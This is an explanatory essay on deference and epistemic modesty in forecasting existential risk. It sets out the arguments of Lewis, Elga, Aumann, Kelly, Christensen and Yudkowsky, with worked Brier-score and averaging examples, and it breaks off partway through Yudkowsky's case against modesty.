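# Deferring to others or trusting one's own estimate when forecasting existential risk

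## What it means to defer, and what an existential-risk estimate is

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have estimated the chance of such an outcome by some date, often 2100, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Anyone who works on the question therefore has to decide how far to move towards the estimates of others who have thought about it. Philosophers discuss the general problem as "peer disagreement", while bloggers and forecasters interested in existential risk usually call it "epistemic modesty".

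Take a forecaster who has spent a year on the chance of human extinction by 2100. Her own reasoning brings her to 20%. She then learns that a panel of nineteen people with good forecasting records has considered the same question, and that each of them gives 0.5%. (Nineteen identical answers would be odd in real life, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

She must now decide what to believe, what to say when a journalist or a ministry asks her for a number, and what to do with her career, money or vote.

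The answers can differ. Suppose she ends up believing 2%. If she announces only that, anyone who later averages the published estimates will count the panel twice, once directly and once through her, and won't learn that a year's work led her to 20%. So there is a case for stating a figure other than the one she believes, provided she labels it. Her actions depend on the stakes as well as the probability. If a 1% chance of extinction would be enough for her to change jobs, the difference between 2% and 20% doesn't affect that decision, though it might greatly affect how a government sets its budget.

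### The terms

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The forecaster's 20% is her *own impression*, the credence she reaches from the evidence and arguments alone. Those arguments can include the panel's. If a panel member shows her that a virus could not spread in the way she had assumed, and she lowers her credence to 15%, then 15% is her own impression. It does not take into account the mere fact that the panel believes 0.5%. Once she also considers that fact and how reliable she thinks the panel is, she has an *all-things-considered estimate*.

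The line between an impression and a belief is sometimes blurry. According to *Independent impression*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, the economist Robin Hanson pointed this out in 2009. He asked whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia was his impression or his belief. The forecaster has not measured any virus's mutation rate herself. She can say what she would think about extinction if she had never heard of the panel, but she would have no view left if she set aside everything she has taken on trust from biologists.

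To defer is to adopt another person's or group's credence because they hold it, and not because their argument persuades. The philosopher Adam Elga gives an exact version for the case of complete deference. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, takes his local weather forecaster as the example: given that her probability for rain is 60%, his is 60% too. In general, for any claim H that he leaves to her,

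P(H | her credence in H is x) = x.

Elga's deference to his weather forecaster combines two kinds of trust. He trusts that she has all the information he has and more, and he trusts how she reasons from it. If he has secretly been seeding the clouds, he may still trust her reasoning, but he should adopt the credence she *would* have if she knew about the seeding. Similarly, if someone forecasting extinction has seen unpublished laboratory results, they should defer to the estimate the panel would give after reading those results, though they can only guess what it would be.

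According to Elga, complete deference is rare. He would conclude that a weather forecaster had gone mad if she predicted a rain of eggplants. Most deference is partial. One person moves some of the way towards the other's view, and how far depends on how the two compare. An epistemic peer is someone as likely as oneself to be right on a given question, and a superior is someone more likely. Elga tests for peerhood by supposing that the two people will disagree about the question and asking who will probably be mistaken. Other philosophers define a peer by a list of qualities, such as intelligence, thoroughness and familiarity with the evidence. The choice of definition affects whom an existential-risk forecaster counts as a peer. She could grant that the panel matches her on every listed quality and still expect its members to be the ones who are wrong about extinction, perhaps because they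 spent only an afternoon on it.

### Two meanings of "inside view"

Arguments about deference often use the phrase "inside view", which has more than one sense. One comes from psychology. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* illustrates it with an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in which a team wants to predict how long it will need to design a school curriculum. The team takes the inside view if it studies this particular curriculum and the people designing it, and the outside view if it looks up how long earlier teams took to design similar curricula.

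The EA Forum's entry also lists a use in which "inside" means the first-person perspective rather than an onlooker's. This is close to the sense common among forecasters, where "my inside view is 20%" means only "my own impression is 20%".

People also use "inside view" even more loosely. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, proposed replacing the term "outside view" with more specific ones. The copy of his post on the site of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, lists things people describe as "inside view", including having a detailed causal model and deferring to the few people one trusts most. Such deference is hard to reconcile with the idea of having one's own impression.

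Suppose the forecaster discards her detailed scenarios and starts again from how long mammal species tend to last and how often new weapons have led to the disasters people feared from them. She arrives at 3%. She used only the outside view, but the 3% is her own impression and she hasn't deferred, because she didn't take anyone else's credence into account. Now suppose she instead adopts a colleague's 30% because she trusts him, and he got it from an elaborate model of one particular catastrophe. She is deferring, even though he used the inside view to reach his estimate.

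Deference seems to be one of several outside-view methods, since it reasons that people with similar track records have usually been right, so these people are probably right now. Writers on modesty tend to group these methods together. In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis imagines trying to talk his mother out of betting against Google's shares. He could tell her that most day traders make little money, or that the whole family thinks it a bad idea. Lewis counts both replies as modesty because both treat the thinker as a member of a group and consider how such people fare, but only the second relies on what anyone else believes about her plan.

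### Why nobody can score these forecasts

People have reason to defer to weather forecasters, because thousands of their public forecasts have proved right. People who forecast extinction cannot build a record like that, for several reasons that reinforce one another.

Human extinction has never happened, so forecasters have no past cases to count. They have only related records, such as those of other species, wars and pandemics, and must judge which are relevant. Humanity's long survival is by itself weak evidence that the risk is low, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to observe it.

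A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives to 2100, the forecaster's 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04, the panel's 0.5% scores 0.000025, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect score. If humanity dies out, her forecast would score 0.64 and the panel's 0.99, but no one would be alive to calculate the scores. A forecaster normally gets her best expected Brier score by reporting the probability she believes. But extinction forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, in which case the lowest forecast always scores best, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would say zero whatever she believed.

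Survival would be only weak evidence about which estimate was better. The panel gave it a 99.5% chance and the forecaster gave it 80%, so survival would favour the panel by a ratio of about 1.24. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible should then move from 50% to about 55% in the panel's favour, after waiting most of a century. Existential catastrophes short of extinction would leave people alive to check the forecasts, but those people could not confirm by any given date that the loss was permanent.

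A forecaster could in principle show that her small probabilities are accurate by testing them on other rare events. The usual check is to gather all the occasions on which she said 1% and see whether about one in a hundred of the events happened. But if she has said 1% on a hundred unrelated questions, it would be unsurprising for none of the events to have happened. The chance of that is 37% if the true rate is 1%, and 90% if it is 0.1%. She would need about three hundred questions in which no event happened to rule out a true rate of 1% at the conventional 5% level, and about three thousand to rule out 0.1%. A good record on elections and interest rates, where most of the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, does not show that her small probabilities are accurate.

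The remaining evidence is indirect, such as short-term records, forecasts of events on the way to a catastrophe, and the quality of people's arguments. Using it requires judging how well skill on one sort of question carries over to another, and reasonable people disagree about that. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a post by a doctoral researcher who tries to follow the experts, shows how uncertain the resulting estimate can be. The researcher could not decide whether the experts were AI safety researchers, who choose the field because they already worry, or AI researchers in general, many of whom seem not to have considered the arguments they reject. The researcher gave a range of 0.1% to 95% when asked for the chance of permanent catastrophe if AI reaches roughly human level within 10 to 40 years.

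### Weak and strong modesty

Weak modesty is the view that other people's opinions are at least some evidence, and almost everyone accepts it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you remember the family piano standing in the living room, but your sister remembers it in the den. She lived in the house too and her memory is as good as yours, so you have a reason to doubt your own. In Lewis's example, you think the bins are collected on Thursday, but your neighbours all put theirs out on Tuesday. On this view, the forecaster should lower their 20% estimate, but lowering it to 19% would be enough.

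Under the strong form, which Lewis defends, the forecaster should give her own conviction no more weight than any other peer's. If she regards the nineteen panellists as peers, a simple average of the twenty estimates gives (19 × 0.5% + 20%) / 20, or about 1.5%. If she regards them as superiors, she should go lower. Her year of work counts only through the one estimate it produced. Lewis also separates modesty in theory (such considerations *ought* to shape one's credences) from modesty in practice (one should actually use them when forming credences). Somebody might accept the first but doubt the second because they think people are bad at identifying their peers.

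Nick Beckstead takes an intermediate position in *Common sense as a prior*. He agrees that equally competent people should combine their probabilities impartially, but only as a rough practical guideline with a limited scope, and he would listen to a trusted subset of people rather than to humanity at large.

### From Finney and Hanson to Lewis and Yudkowsky

The modern debate grew out of a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners with the same prior beliefs cannot both know exactly what the other thinks and still disagree. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, argued that similar results hold under much weaker assumptions. They concluded that ordinary people disagree all the time because each privately assumes that he reasons better than others, an assumption he would criticise in anyone else.

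Hanson took the subject to the group blog Overcoming Bias, where Eliezer Yudkowsky was already raising objections. Yudkowsky was also writing about existential risk in this period, and *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) is his draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes. His December 2006 post *The Modesty Argument* argued against the idea that two people who still disagree after hearing each other out should keep moving towards each other until they agree. One of his counterexamples, quoted in the later post *Timeless Modesty?*, is George, a Verizon customer who was right that 0.002 cents is not 0.002 dollars, though five levels of customer support told him his arithmetic was wrong. In the comments to *The Modesty Argument*, Yudkowsky said he was happy to follow the modest procedure with someone he saw as an equal, but objected to making it universal.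 Hanson replied that believing you are in George's position is a very unreliable sign that you are.

Hal Finney, a cryptographer and another contributor to the blog, made the boldest case for the other side in March 2007. In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, he proposed to treat the average opinion of all humanity as a better guide than his own judgement on most issues, and to depart from it only for very strong reasons. A reader's response, *Believing in the Majority* (2007), doubts that he entirely meant it. Hanson was sympathetic, but his reply, *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, lists awkward questions, including whether babies get a vote, what to do if the average differs from the view of the obvious experts, and whether the average should be linear or geometric. The last question matters for existential risk because the linear average of 20% and 0.5% is about 10%, while the geometric average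 is about 3%.

The debate also produced terms for people's own impressions, meaning what they would believe if others' disagreement did not sway them. Finney's *Naming beliefs* (2008) responded to a reader's complaint that there was no good word for these beliefs, and argued that they may be the more useful ones to know, even for majoritarians. The EA Forum's history credits Yudkowsky with suggesting "independent impression". The distinction was then little used until about 2017.

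That autumn Lewis published his defence of strong modesty, and Yudkowsky published a book attacking modesty. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a November blog post, responded to the book. After finishing the post, its writer found that Lewis had made very similar points a few days earlier. Lewis holds that an outsider with no stake would give equally reliable people equal weight, and that it cannot matter which of them is you. Yudkowsky holds that such a rule makes people disregard what they know about their own reasoning and other people's.

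Neither was writing mainly about estimates of extinction, though both worked on risks of that kind. Lewis's job at the time was to study global catastrophic biological risks, and he lists that subject as one of the few where a person might have no close peers to defer to. Even there, he thinks it helps to imagine a crowd of equally reasonable people looking at the same evidence and ask whether they would agree.

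## The argument for giving others' estimates the same weight as one's own

Lewis's case for strong modesty begins with two people looking at a tree. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at telling trees apart, and they disagree about whether this one is an oak. They argue until each knows every consideration the other has. Adam still thinks the probability is 0.8, and Beatrice still thinks it is 0.4. Oliver hasn't seen the tree, but he hears both numbers and knows that the two are peers. According to Lewis, all three should now believe 0.6. The argument goes like this:

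1. Adam and Beatrice are equally likely to be right about the tree, and both of them know it.
2. They have the same evidence about it.
3. Oliver has no reason to favour one of them over the other, so his best credence is halfway between theirs, at 0.6.
4. Adam knows nothing that would justify a different credence from Oliver's, and neither does Beatrice.
5. Adam and Beatrice should therefore believe 0.6 as well.

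We can check Oliver's choice with Brier scores, where lower is better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, which averages 0.20, while Oliver's credence of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it isn't an oak, they score 0.64 and 0.16, which averages 0.40, while 0.6 scores 0.36. Either way, Oliver does better by 0.04 than he could expect to do by tossing a coin to decide whom to copy. For any two credences a and b, the gain from averaging them is (a − b)²/4. Oliver won't beat whichever of the two is closer to the truth, but he can't tell which one that is.

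People tend to resist applying Oliver's reasoning to Adam, because Adam has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Lewis replies that a credence is a summary of the considerations behind it, so Adam's 0.8 already reflects the leaves. If Adam accepts 0.6 and then goes back up to 0.7 because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he has counted them twice. He has in effect given his own estimate three times the weight of Beatrice's (¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.7).

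If Beatrice does the same, she ends up at 0.5, and Oliver can make money from the pair. He sells Adam a ticket for 70p that pays £1 if the tree is an oak, buys an identical ticket from Beatrice for 50p, and keeps 20p whatever the tree is. His profit proves that Adam and Beatrice are jointly making a mistake, but not that the mistake is Adam's. Adam could say it is Beatrice's, but he would need a reason to think so, and he has already granted that she is as likely to be right as he is.

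Lewis concedes that splitting the difference is only approximately right. He borrows an example from Hal Finney in which someone flips two coins out of sight. One person learns that the first coin came up heads, another learns that the second did, and each reports a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. Once they hear each other's reports, they should both move to 1, because anyone who had learned that a coin came up tails would have reported 0.

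Something similar could happen with extinction. Suppose two researchers start with an estimate of 5%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that would raise anyone's estimate from 5% to 20%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 4.75, so someone who had both should estimate about 54%, even though neither researcher is above 20%. Adam and Beatrice don't have this problem because they have shared all their evidence. Lewis expects that a more exact rule would give an answer close to the midpoint anyway. That seems plausible for people who have talked at length, but less so for people who have only seen each other's numbers in a survey.

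The weights also change when the two people aren't peers. If Beatrice's errors are typically half the size of Adam's, and independent of his, the most accurate combination gives her estimate four fifths of the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.48. Lewis gives the extreme example of someone who has read an atomic clock and so learns practically nothing more about the time from a sundial.

### Averaging many estimates

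Lewis extends the argument to larger groups by treating people as unreliable instruments. A scientist with a poor thermometer takes several readings and averages them. In the same way, when people guess how many sweets are in a jar, their average usually beats nearly all the individual guesses. Suppose that each guess equals the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of that error, a measure of its typical size. If n people guess independently, the typical error of their average is

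σ / √n.

Ten people together have about a third of one person's error, and a hundred have a tenth.

Giving each peer's estimate the same weight as your own helps with a puzzle in the blog post *Epistemic modesty*. If you believe something at 80% and meet an equally well-placed person who believes it at 20%, it seems that you should both move to 50%. But someone who has already taken account of what everybody thinks should hardly move on meeting one more person. Both are right, because the first peer you count gets half the weight and the nineteenth gets a twentieth. A forecaster who has already counted a panel of nineteen therefore needn't move far when she meets another sceptic.

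The formula assumes that people's errors are independent. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of σ² each and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the typical error of the average:

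σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a hundred forecasters and ρ = 0.25, the error of the average is about 0.51σ, roughly the same as for four independent forecasters. Ten such forecasters are about as accurate as three independent ones, so recruiting ninety more adds the equivalent of less than one independent forecaster. The error never falls below half of a single person's, however many people join.

Errors in estimates of existential risk are probably correlated. The people who make these estimates have often read the same few books and started from the same historical comparisons, and some have already moved their estimates towards one another's. But nobody can measure ρ for extinction forecasts without knowing the true probability, so 0.25 is only an illustration.

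Correlation also affects how much weight a forecaster should give herself. In the earlier example, a forecaster reached 20% after a year's work and then met nineteen people who all believed 0.5%. If the panellists' errors have a correlation of 0.25 with one another, but hers are independent of theirs because she worked alone from different material, the panel's average has a variance of about 0.29σ², against σ² for her own estimate. Expected error is then smallest when her estimate gets 22% of the weight, compared with the 5% it would get if all twenty people counted equally. Averaging the percentages directly gives 4.9% with the first weighting and 1.5% with the second.

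Oliver would give her the same 22%, so she isn't favouring herself. But if her errors are as correlated with the panellists' as theirs are with each other's, the simple headcount is best. The right weight therefore depends on whether she really used different material, and people who have worked alone may easily overestimate how different theirs was.

Condorcet's jury theorem is the corresponding result for yes-or-no questions. As Daoust explains in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, it applies to jurors who are equally reliable, more likely than not to be right, and independent of one another. The majority of such jurors is more likely to be right than any one of them. If 99 jurors are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Daoust stresses that the group is this reliable only while its members keep voting by their own standards, which are individually less reliable.

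Elga uses Condorcet's reasoning to defend equal weight against the complaint that your own careful thought should count for more than one part in a hundred, even if you have 99 peers. He thinks it shouldn't if the 99 assessed the question independently. If you got one answer to a sum and 99 equally good arithmeticians got another, you would quickly conclude that you had made a mistake. But we know that people usually get sums right. If the jurors were each right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and no one has been able to check whether extinction forecasters are usually right or usually wrong.

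### Aumann's theorem

The case of Adam and Beatrice assumes that the two have finished exchanging reasons, but the theorem that began the modern debate concerns people who exchange only their credences. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts from, and a posterior is the probability they reach after learning more. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

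Cowen and Hanson explain the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speeding away and estimate its age. Suppose it is common knowledge that John's estimate is X years and Mary's is Y. Across all the possible situations in which this is common knowledge, John notices different things but always estimates X. So if he knew only that he was in one of these situations, he should still estimate X. By the same reasoning, Mary should estimate Y if she knew only that. But they would then have the same information, and since they also have the same prior, X must equal Y. The proof for probabilities is the same. If C is the set of situations, then P(A | C) must equal both John's probability for A and Mary's.

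The theorem doesn't determine which estimate they will agree on. In Finney's example both people go to 1, well away from the average. But the theorem does constrain how their estimates should change as they talk. If John says that the car is six years old and Mary, having heard him, says three, she should be unable to predict whether his next estimate will be above or below three. Real people can usually predict it, because they expect the other person to stick to his or her earlier estimate.

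Cowen and Hanson's main contribution is to collect results that rest on much weaker assumptions than perfect reasoning and endless layers of mutual knowledge. John and Mary don't have to know each other's exact estimates, as long as it is common knowledge that his is at least as high as hers. Small doubts about whether the other is honest, or whether they heard correctly, permit only small disagreements. They can have all sorts of biases, as long as each has what Cowen and Hanson call a "rational core", a part of the mind that allows for the unreliability of the rest. Similar results hold for people who can't do all the calculations an ideal reasoner would.

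Cowen and Hanson's argument requires the assumption of a common prior. Two perfectly rational people who start from different probabilities can disagree forever. Cowen and Hanson accept this, but they doubt that it excuses most of the disagreements we see. Human DNA doesn't have room for detailed opinions on everything people argue about. It might have room for a general conviction that one reasons better than others, but they object to that conviction for two reasons. First, John's experience and education may help predict whether he is right, but the fact that "I" am John does not. Second, an arbitrary process gave John his prior and Mary hers, and if John discovered that an arbitrary process had altered one of his memories, he would want to correct it.

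Existential-risk forecasters lack a common prior. One might start from how long species tend to last and put extinction this century at 0.1%, while another starts from the pace of new weapons development and puts it at 10%. If both then agree that a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of extinction by five, their estimates rise to about 0.5% and 36%. On most topics, accumulating data would eventually bring their estimates together, but there is very little data on existential risk.

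The assumption of common knowledge fails too. Most of these people know one another's views from surveys and published figures, which may be years old and may use different definitions of catastrophe. They rarely exchange estimates repeatedly until the estimates stop changing. The results about small doubts don't help much here because the doubts are too large.

So a forecaster can't cite Aumann to prove that she and the panel must agree. Part of Cowen and Hanson's argument still has some force, though. Her starting point needn't be self-flattering, since she might think it the right one for anybody. But if she started with species lifetimes only because she happened to read a palaeontologist first, she has some reason to average over the other starting points she could have had.

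### The horse race and the restaurant bill

Philosophers have a version of the argument that doesn't assume a common prior. In one example, you and a friend watch a race between two horses, and you consider her as good a judge of races as you are. You become confident that Horse A won, and she becomes equally confident that Horse B won. Elga argues that you should now think each of you is equally likely to be right.

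Suppose instead that you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own verdict. The disagreement would then give you some evidence that you are the better judge. After a hundred such disagreements, without ever learning who was right, you would believe that you had been right in about seventy and were therefore a much better judge than she is. You would have reached this conclusion merely by comparing her answers with yours, which Elga finds absurd. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "bootstrapping".

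The example fits extinction forecasting unusually well, because forecasters actually do compare estimates for years without learning the result. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% may conclude that a colleague is complacent because he gives 0.5% for extinction, 1% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. She is bootstrapping if her only grounds are that his numbers are lower than hers.

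David Christensen, who also defends such views, raised the best-known difficulty for them. In his example, you and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner, and you calculate that each share is $28 while she calculates $280. It seems obvious that you should trust your answer, even though you considered her your equal at arithmetic before you compared answers.

Elga agrees, and his equal weight view does not always require giving both estimates equal weight. It says you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been beforehand that you would be right if a disagreement arose in these circumstances. "Beforehand" means setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question and your friend's answer to it. If you know that she can't think straight in hot weather, and beforehand you were 80% confident that she would be the mistaken one in a disagreement on a hot day, then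 when you disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken.

In the bill case, the relevant circumstance is that her answer strikes you as insane. Most people would say beforehand that an answer that strikes them as insane is probably wrong. Now suppose she also finds your answer insane, and in earlier disputes like this each of you has had to back down about half the time. Elga thinks you should then give the two answers equal credence, and that doing so no longer seems strange.

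Bogardus (2009) defends equal weight but finds both Elga's and Christensen's treatments of such cases inadequate. His own explanation depends on the difference between knowing something from reports and being directly acquainted with it. On Elga's account, a person's sense that an answer is absurd deserves only as much trust as its track record supports. People can trust that sense about restaurant bills because they have checked many bills. When a forecaster finds 0.5% absurdly low for extinction and the panel finds 20% absurdly high, neither has such a record, and the situation looks like the one in which each diner finds the other's answer absurd.

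### Whether the evidence itself still counts

The most direct objection to splitting the difference is that it ignores who read the evidence correctly. Elga quotes Thomas Kelly, who argued in 2005 that when two people with the same evidence reach different conclusions, the more reasonable one is typically the one whose conclusion the evidence supports. If the leaves do make an oak likely, and Adam has seen this but Beatrice has missed it, on Kelly's account Adam may stay near 0.8 and Beatrice should move her estimate close to his.

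Kelly (2010) discusses a horse race like Elga's, in which it is reasonable to suspend judgement until more evidence arrives. He denies that disagreements in general work this way. On his "total evidence view", reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. The view is most attractive when both people have made a mistake. Suppose the leaves, properly understood, support a credence of only 0.1, and Adam and Beatrice have both misread them. It would be odd if they could make 0.6 a reasonable credence by averaging their mistakes.

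Elga replies that Adam can't make use of the difference. Even if you have judged a series of races far better than your friend, comparing your verdicts with hers gives you no evidence that you have. Likewise, Adam can consult the leaves only by reading them, and Beatrice disputes his reading. If he adopts the policy "stick to your guns when you have read the evidence correctly", he will stick to his guns every time, because he will always think he has read the evidence correctly.

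Kelly seems right that averaging two misreadings can't produce a good reading, but Elga also seems right that this doesn't help Adam decide what to do. Still, Kelly's point is a reason for Adam and Beatrice to go back to the tree together before averaging. Lewis agrees that discussion makes the average more accurate, because people catch each other's mistakes. He adds that averaging is much faster than discussion, and that people should still split whatever disagreement remains after they talk.

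### Whether real opponents are peers

The symmetry argument also depends on Adam and Beatrice being peers, and people who disagree about a difficult question may rarely be peers. Elga himself thinks they rarely are, and he needs this claim because the equal weight view would otherwise seem to force people to suspend judgement on nearly everything their clever friends dispute.

Elga's example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be the one who is mistaken, and by Elga's definition Beth isn't her peer on the question. With a multiplication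 problem, by contrast, you can judge whether someone is good at multiplying without taking a view on the particular answer.

One worry is that Ann will end up listening only to people who already agree with her. Elga answers that she should still hear Beth's arguments with an open mind, and that even people on the same side disagree about some things. A friend who differs from you on only a few related matters may be nearly your peer, and then you should move a good way towards her view, further than most people do. But he thinks only a small share of disagreements on hotly disputed matters are this shallow, so his view doesn't force people to suspend judgement on all of them. A critic might say that Ann should treat all the linked questions as one big disagreement and defer to Beth on that. Elga replies that once Ann has set aside her views on all those questions, she has no definite opinion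 left about how reliable Beth is, so the equal weight view doesn't determine what she should believe.

Disputes about extinction often resemble Ann and Beth's. Those who put the risk at 20% and those who put it at 0.5% tend to disagree about how quickly technology advances, how well governments respond to warnings, and whether the past is any guide. Elga's account would let each side discount the other on these grounds, but this gives little support to the forecaster's 20%. If she sets aside every linked question and can no longer say who is more reliable, she loses her reason both for deferring to the panel and for thinking that she does better than it.

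A forecaster may think her estimate is better than the experts' because she has evidence or an argument that they lack. Lewis suggests that she forecast what they would believe after seeing it, and preferably show it to them. If her best argument raises their estimate from 0.5% to 5%, she was right about how strong it is. If their estimate rises only to 0.6%, she should conclude that the argument is weaker than she thought. Many people with bad arguments have said that their critics failed to understand them, so she should be wary of explaining the result that way.

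Another argument for modesty doesn't require anyone to find a peer. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) imagines Jocko, a philosopher with strong opinions on many controversial questions. In a 2020 survey that put 100 questions to philosophers, two respondents picked at random were likely to disagree on about half. The answers didn't sort into a few big schools of thought, so Jocko can't suppose he was just lucky enough to join the right one. To be right about most of his strong opinions, he would have to be extremely lucky or extraordinarily talented, and it would be immodest of him to be confident that he is.

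Christensen compares this with learning that you are short of oxygen, a condition in which people feel clear-headed but make many errors. If you know that people in that state get only a sixth of their calculations right, you should have a credence of about 1/6 in your own answer, however obvious it seems. This holds even if no one has disagreed with you, and he thinks the same applies to a new philosophical theory that nobody has had a chance to dispute.

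If competent people's estimates of existential risk range from a fraction of a percent to tens of percent, most of those people must be far from the truth, whatever it is. A forecaster who refuses to call any particular critic a peer still has to explain why she isn't one of the people who are far off. But this argument gives her less direction than Lewis's. It gives her a reason to trust her estimate less, as learning that she was short of oxygen would, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

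### Whether modesty refutes itself

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that people who hold the equal weight view must, by their own rule, become less confident in it, because some of their peers reject it. This objection applies especially strongly to Lewis, who would defer to experts and acknowledges that only a minority of epistemologists accept views like his.

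Lewis offers what he calls incomplete defences. Epistemologists who reject equal weight may mean only that people are entitled to stand firm, not that doing so makes them more accurate. If so, there may be less disagreement about which policy gets closer to the truth. But Lewis recognizes that the problem can return, because a modest person might also have to be modest about whether accuracy is what matters.

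Lewis's broader defence is that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves. Someone who thinks we should weigh rival moral theories by their plausibility will struggle to say how to weigh rival ways of weighing. Milder forms of modesty have the same difficulty, since a person who gives some weight to disagreement must give some to those who would give it none, then revise how much weight to give disagreement, and so on. The only view that clearly avoids this problem is that disagreement never matters, which implies that the neighbours in Lewis's bin example would give you no reason even to check the collection day. Lewis would rather be modest about everything except modesty, though he admits that this is inelegant.

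Elga reached a similar position in 2010, as Christensen recounts, but he tried to show that the exception is principled. He drew on an argument by the philosopher David Lewis (not the Lewis who wrote about Adam and Beatrice). David Lewis imagined a consumer magazine that rates a rival a best buy and itself unacceptable. Nobody could fully trust such a magazine. Likewise, a method of forming beliefs shouldn't recommend some other method as more accurate. Elga concluded that a rule about deferring to others has to exempt itself to be consistent.

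Christensen isn't satisfied with this, because philosophers arrive at theories about disagreement by the same sort of thinking they use on all other philosophical questions. If that thinking is unreliable enough that they should be modest about those questions, it is hard to see how someone could be fully confident of having found the truth about disagreement when so many colleagues went wrong.

He would apply modesty to itself and accept the consequences. His example is Modini, a philosophy student who forms her beliefs modestly. She is 95% confident of one answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. When she learns that only a little over 70% of decision theorists share her answer, she lowers her confidence to 75%. Then she meets senior students who insist that a rational person relies on their own mind and ignores evidence of their own fallibility. She thinks they know more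 about rationality than she does, so she concludes that they are probably right, but she keeps her confidence at 75%. She now holds a belief that she regards as irrational, which many philosophers think can never be reasonable.

One might defend Modini by saying that she cares more about being accurate than about being rational, and that she expects her modest credence to be more accurate. Christensen thinks this defense works for her but not for everyone. A thoroughly modest person may also defer to others about what accuracy is, and could adopt a measure that favors a more extreme credence. For example, if inaccuracy is the distance from the truth rather than the square of that distance, someone who is 75% confident should expect an error of 0.375 from a credence of 0.75, but only 0.275 from a credence of 0.95.

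His own, simpler answer is that evidence of a belief's irrationality usually matters because it is also evidence of a mistake caused by something like fatigue, bias or lack of oxygen. Modini has learned only that her belief fails the senior students' test. That gives her no more reason to revise it than learning that a die is red would give her to change her odds on rolling a two. Likewise, a forecaster could lose confidence in the equal weight view because most epistemologists reject it, and still reasonably move towards the panel, because she would still have equally good evidence that people make large errors about extinction.

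*Epistemic modesty* raises a related worry, that self-doubt never stops. You notice that your way of reasoning might be flawed, so you adopt a slightly less confident version. That version might be flawed too, so you adopt another, and in the end you believe hardly anything. The post considers whether the later adjustments might be small enough to limit the total loss of confidence. It rejects this because meeting a confident peer can rightly take you all the way to 50%, so the adjustments can't all be small. But a peer's disagreement is new evidence, unlike the mere thought that you might be wrong. You can make a large adjustment for the disagreement and a small one for the thought, and you needn't make the small one more than once.

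## The argument for trusting one's own reasoning over a consensus

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, his 2017 book against modesty, Yudkowsky says people should sometimes trust their own judgement over that of experts. He accepts the stock market's short-term prices over any opinion of his own, but objects to treating every body of experts as if it were that hard to beat. He argues that institutions tend to correct their errors only when somebody gains by it, and that an outsider can often see whether anybody does. He also thinks that someone who wonders how reliable she is should use everything she knows about herself, including whatever distinguishes her from the many people who wrongly think they know better than the experts.

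### Why some errors last

Yudkowsky's opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, uses an old joke in which an economist points to a $20 bill on the pavement and his companion replies that it can't be real, because somebody would have picked it up already. On an ordinary street the companion will sometimes be wrong. When Yudkowsky asked twenty young people whether they had ever found such a bill, five said they had. But a bill that seems to have lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York is probably fake or glued down, because so many people have had the chance to take it.

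When Yudkowsky thinks he sees an error in the price of a heavily traded share, he assumes that he is the one who is wrong. Firms offer large sums to physicists and programmers who can spot mispriced shares, and trading on a mispricing pushes the price towards the right level. Traders soon find out whether they were right, and no committee can stop them from trading.

He took a different view of the Bank of Japan. In the draft of a paper, he had dismissed Japan's monetary policy as deranged, because he thought its central bank wasn't creating enough money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know that. Yudkowsky isn't an economist, and Japan's ageing population or its heavy regulation could also explain its slow growth. Yudkowsky answers by asking who would gain from correcting the bank:

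1. The bank's governors control the money supply, but they get no bonus if the economy grows by a trillion dollars.
2. Investors who think the policy is bad can't profit by betting against Japanese shares, because share prices already reflect the policy.
3. The investors' trades don't change the policy either.
4. A serious error could therefore last for years, even if many people outside the bank knew about it.

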